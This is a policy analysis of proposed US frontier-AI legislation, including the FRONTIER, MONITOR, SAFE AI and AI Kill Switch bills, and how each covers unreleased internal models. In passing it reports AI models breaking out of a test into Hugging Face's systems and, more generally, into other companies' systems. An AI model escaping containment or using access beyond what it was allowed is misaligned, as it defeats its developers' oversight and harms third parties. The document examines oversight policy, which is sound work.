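The length of the report depends on how much has changed. A big jump in ability calls for a full report, while a quarter with little change may need only a statement that the existing safety case still holds. This makes frequent reporting less work, but it also gives the company a reason to write a vague safety case, since a vague one is hard to invalidate. Charnock and colleagues partly address this problem by asking companies to report any new sensitive use of a model, even if they think the existing safety case covers it.

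In April 2025, Stix and colleagues made an earlier set of recommendations, which Charnock and colleagues describe as combining regular reports on internal models with third-party evaluation or an oversight body. Stix and colleagues also worried that a few people inside a company could gain too much power from a model that nobody else had. That worry is a reason to have outside oversight as well as reports, because the people writing the reports may be the ones who benefit from keeping the model secret.

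### The FRONTIER Act

Several bills in Congress would regulate frontier models, but they combine two duties that a bill could impose separately. Disclosure requires a developer to tell somebody about a model, while approval requires it to get permission before releasing or using one.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is mainly a disclosure bill. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and risks by the time it deployed the model. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and a redacted annual audit.

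The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "deploy" in almost the same way as the state laws, so its public report would have the same gap. The larger developers would report catastrophic risks from internal models to a new official in the Commerce Department.

The duty to report incidents is broader than California's. Loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that its models' break-in at Hugging Face was exempt. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier that could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

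The Secretary could then restrict the model, including its development and internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it, which the June letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did not do. Congress would receive a copy of each order. This power is for emergencies, so developers would not need permission in ordinary cases.

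Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, liked the bill's flexibility. It argued that testing methods written into a statute would soon be out of date, whereas competing verifiers could improve theirs. It also wanted the government to be able to act before a catastrophe was imminent. Representative Scott Peters, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to different rules in each state.

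That last advantage may be lost. In November Trahan proposed a revision that would let states keep stronger laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

The industry would prefer a single national rulebook. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure rests on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. The figure also covers AI laws of every kind, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of a quarterly report from a handful of frontier developers.

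### Bills that require permission

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.

Licensing can keep a dangerous product off the market, but requiring approval at release misses models that are never released, just as requiring disclosure at release does. The problem is worse with approval, because a developer that expects a refusal can keep the model and let its staff go on using it. MONITOR might therefore widen the gap between internal and public models unless it also restricts internal use.

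The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, avoids this problem. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before either internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

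The sponsors gave different reasons for the legislation in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Jacobs objected that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and into other companies' systems. Maloy emphasised clear rules, an outside check on companies' work and letting states such as Utah add their own safeguards.

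Requiring tests before internal use creates two practical problems, since someone must decide when use begins and researchers must wait. Evaluators who already work inside the company could reduce both problems, because they would see a model during training and could start early. The draft's timetable is a more immediate weakness, because the Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling at METR's current rate, it would double five times in those 18 months, reaching 32 times today's length.

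Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants duties that start before release. On 30 November he proposed that companies assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Companies might then have to wait another 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. That wait would help disclosure because a report could come out before the model did its most sensitive work. Representative Casar objected that slowing development was not enough and called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

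### Bills that start too late

A bill can easily miss unreleased models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But according to Broadband Breakfast, it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in involved an unreleased model and began in a test, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it.

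The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) up to 60 days to examine a model before release. Developers would also hand over information about its training and safety tests. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. That is a good reason to involve the agency, especially for hacking and weapons tests, but the review would begin only when a company wanted to release the model.

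An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal drew the same criticism. MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, argues in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that without disclosure before training or internal use, the government can't be confident that it knows what companies are building. MIRI still calls the bill a great first step.

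### Who would have heard about Model 2?

Under most of these bills, the government would learn much more than the public. The NSA would receive the detailed evidence under the American AI Security Act, and government evaluators would see it inside the company under the SAFE AI draft. Officials with this access could stop a dangerous model, which a reader of a public report could not do. But the public would have to trust that the officials had examined the evidence carefully, and would learn little about what a model can do from the fact that it was approved.

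The MONITOR Act's approval process would not have applied to Model 2, because Anthropic never tried to release it. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could have received a report on the risks of using the model internally, but the public would have seen at most a redacted audit of whether Anthropic had followed its own framework. Under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators would have tested Model 2 before Anthropic's staff could use it. The outline promises greater transparency, but the public would learn nothing from the government's tests unless the law also required someone to publish the results.

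If Anthropic had published the regular reports that Charnock and colleagues propose, the public would have known that Model 2 existed, how it compared with Fable 5 and what Anthropic used it for, but no one would have gained the power to stop it. Congress could combine public reporting with that power by adding a short quarterly public report to the SAFE AI draft. The government's evaluators would confirm that the company had left out no model more capable than those on sale.
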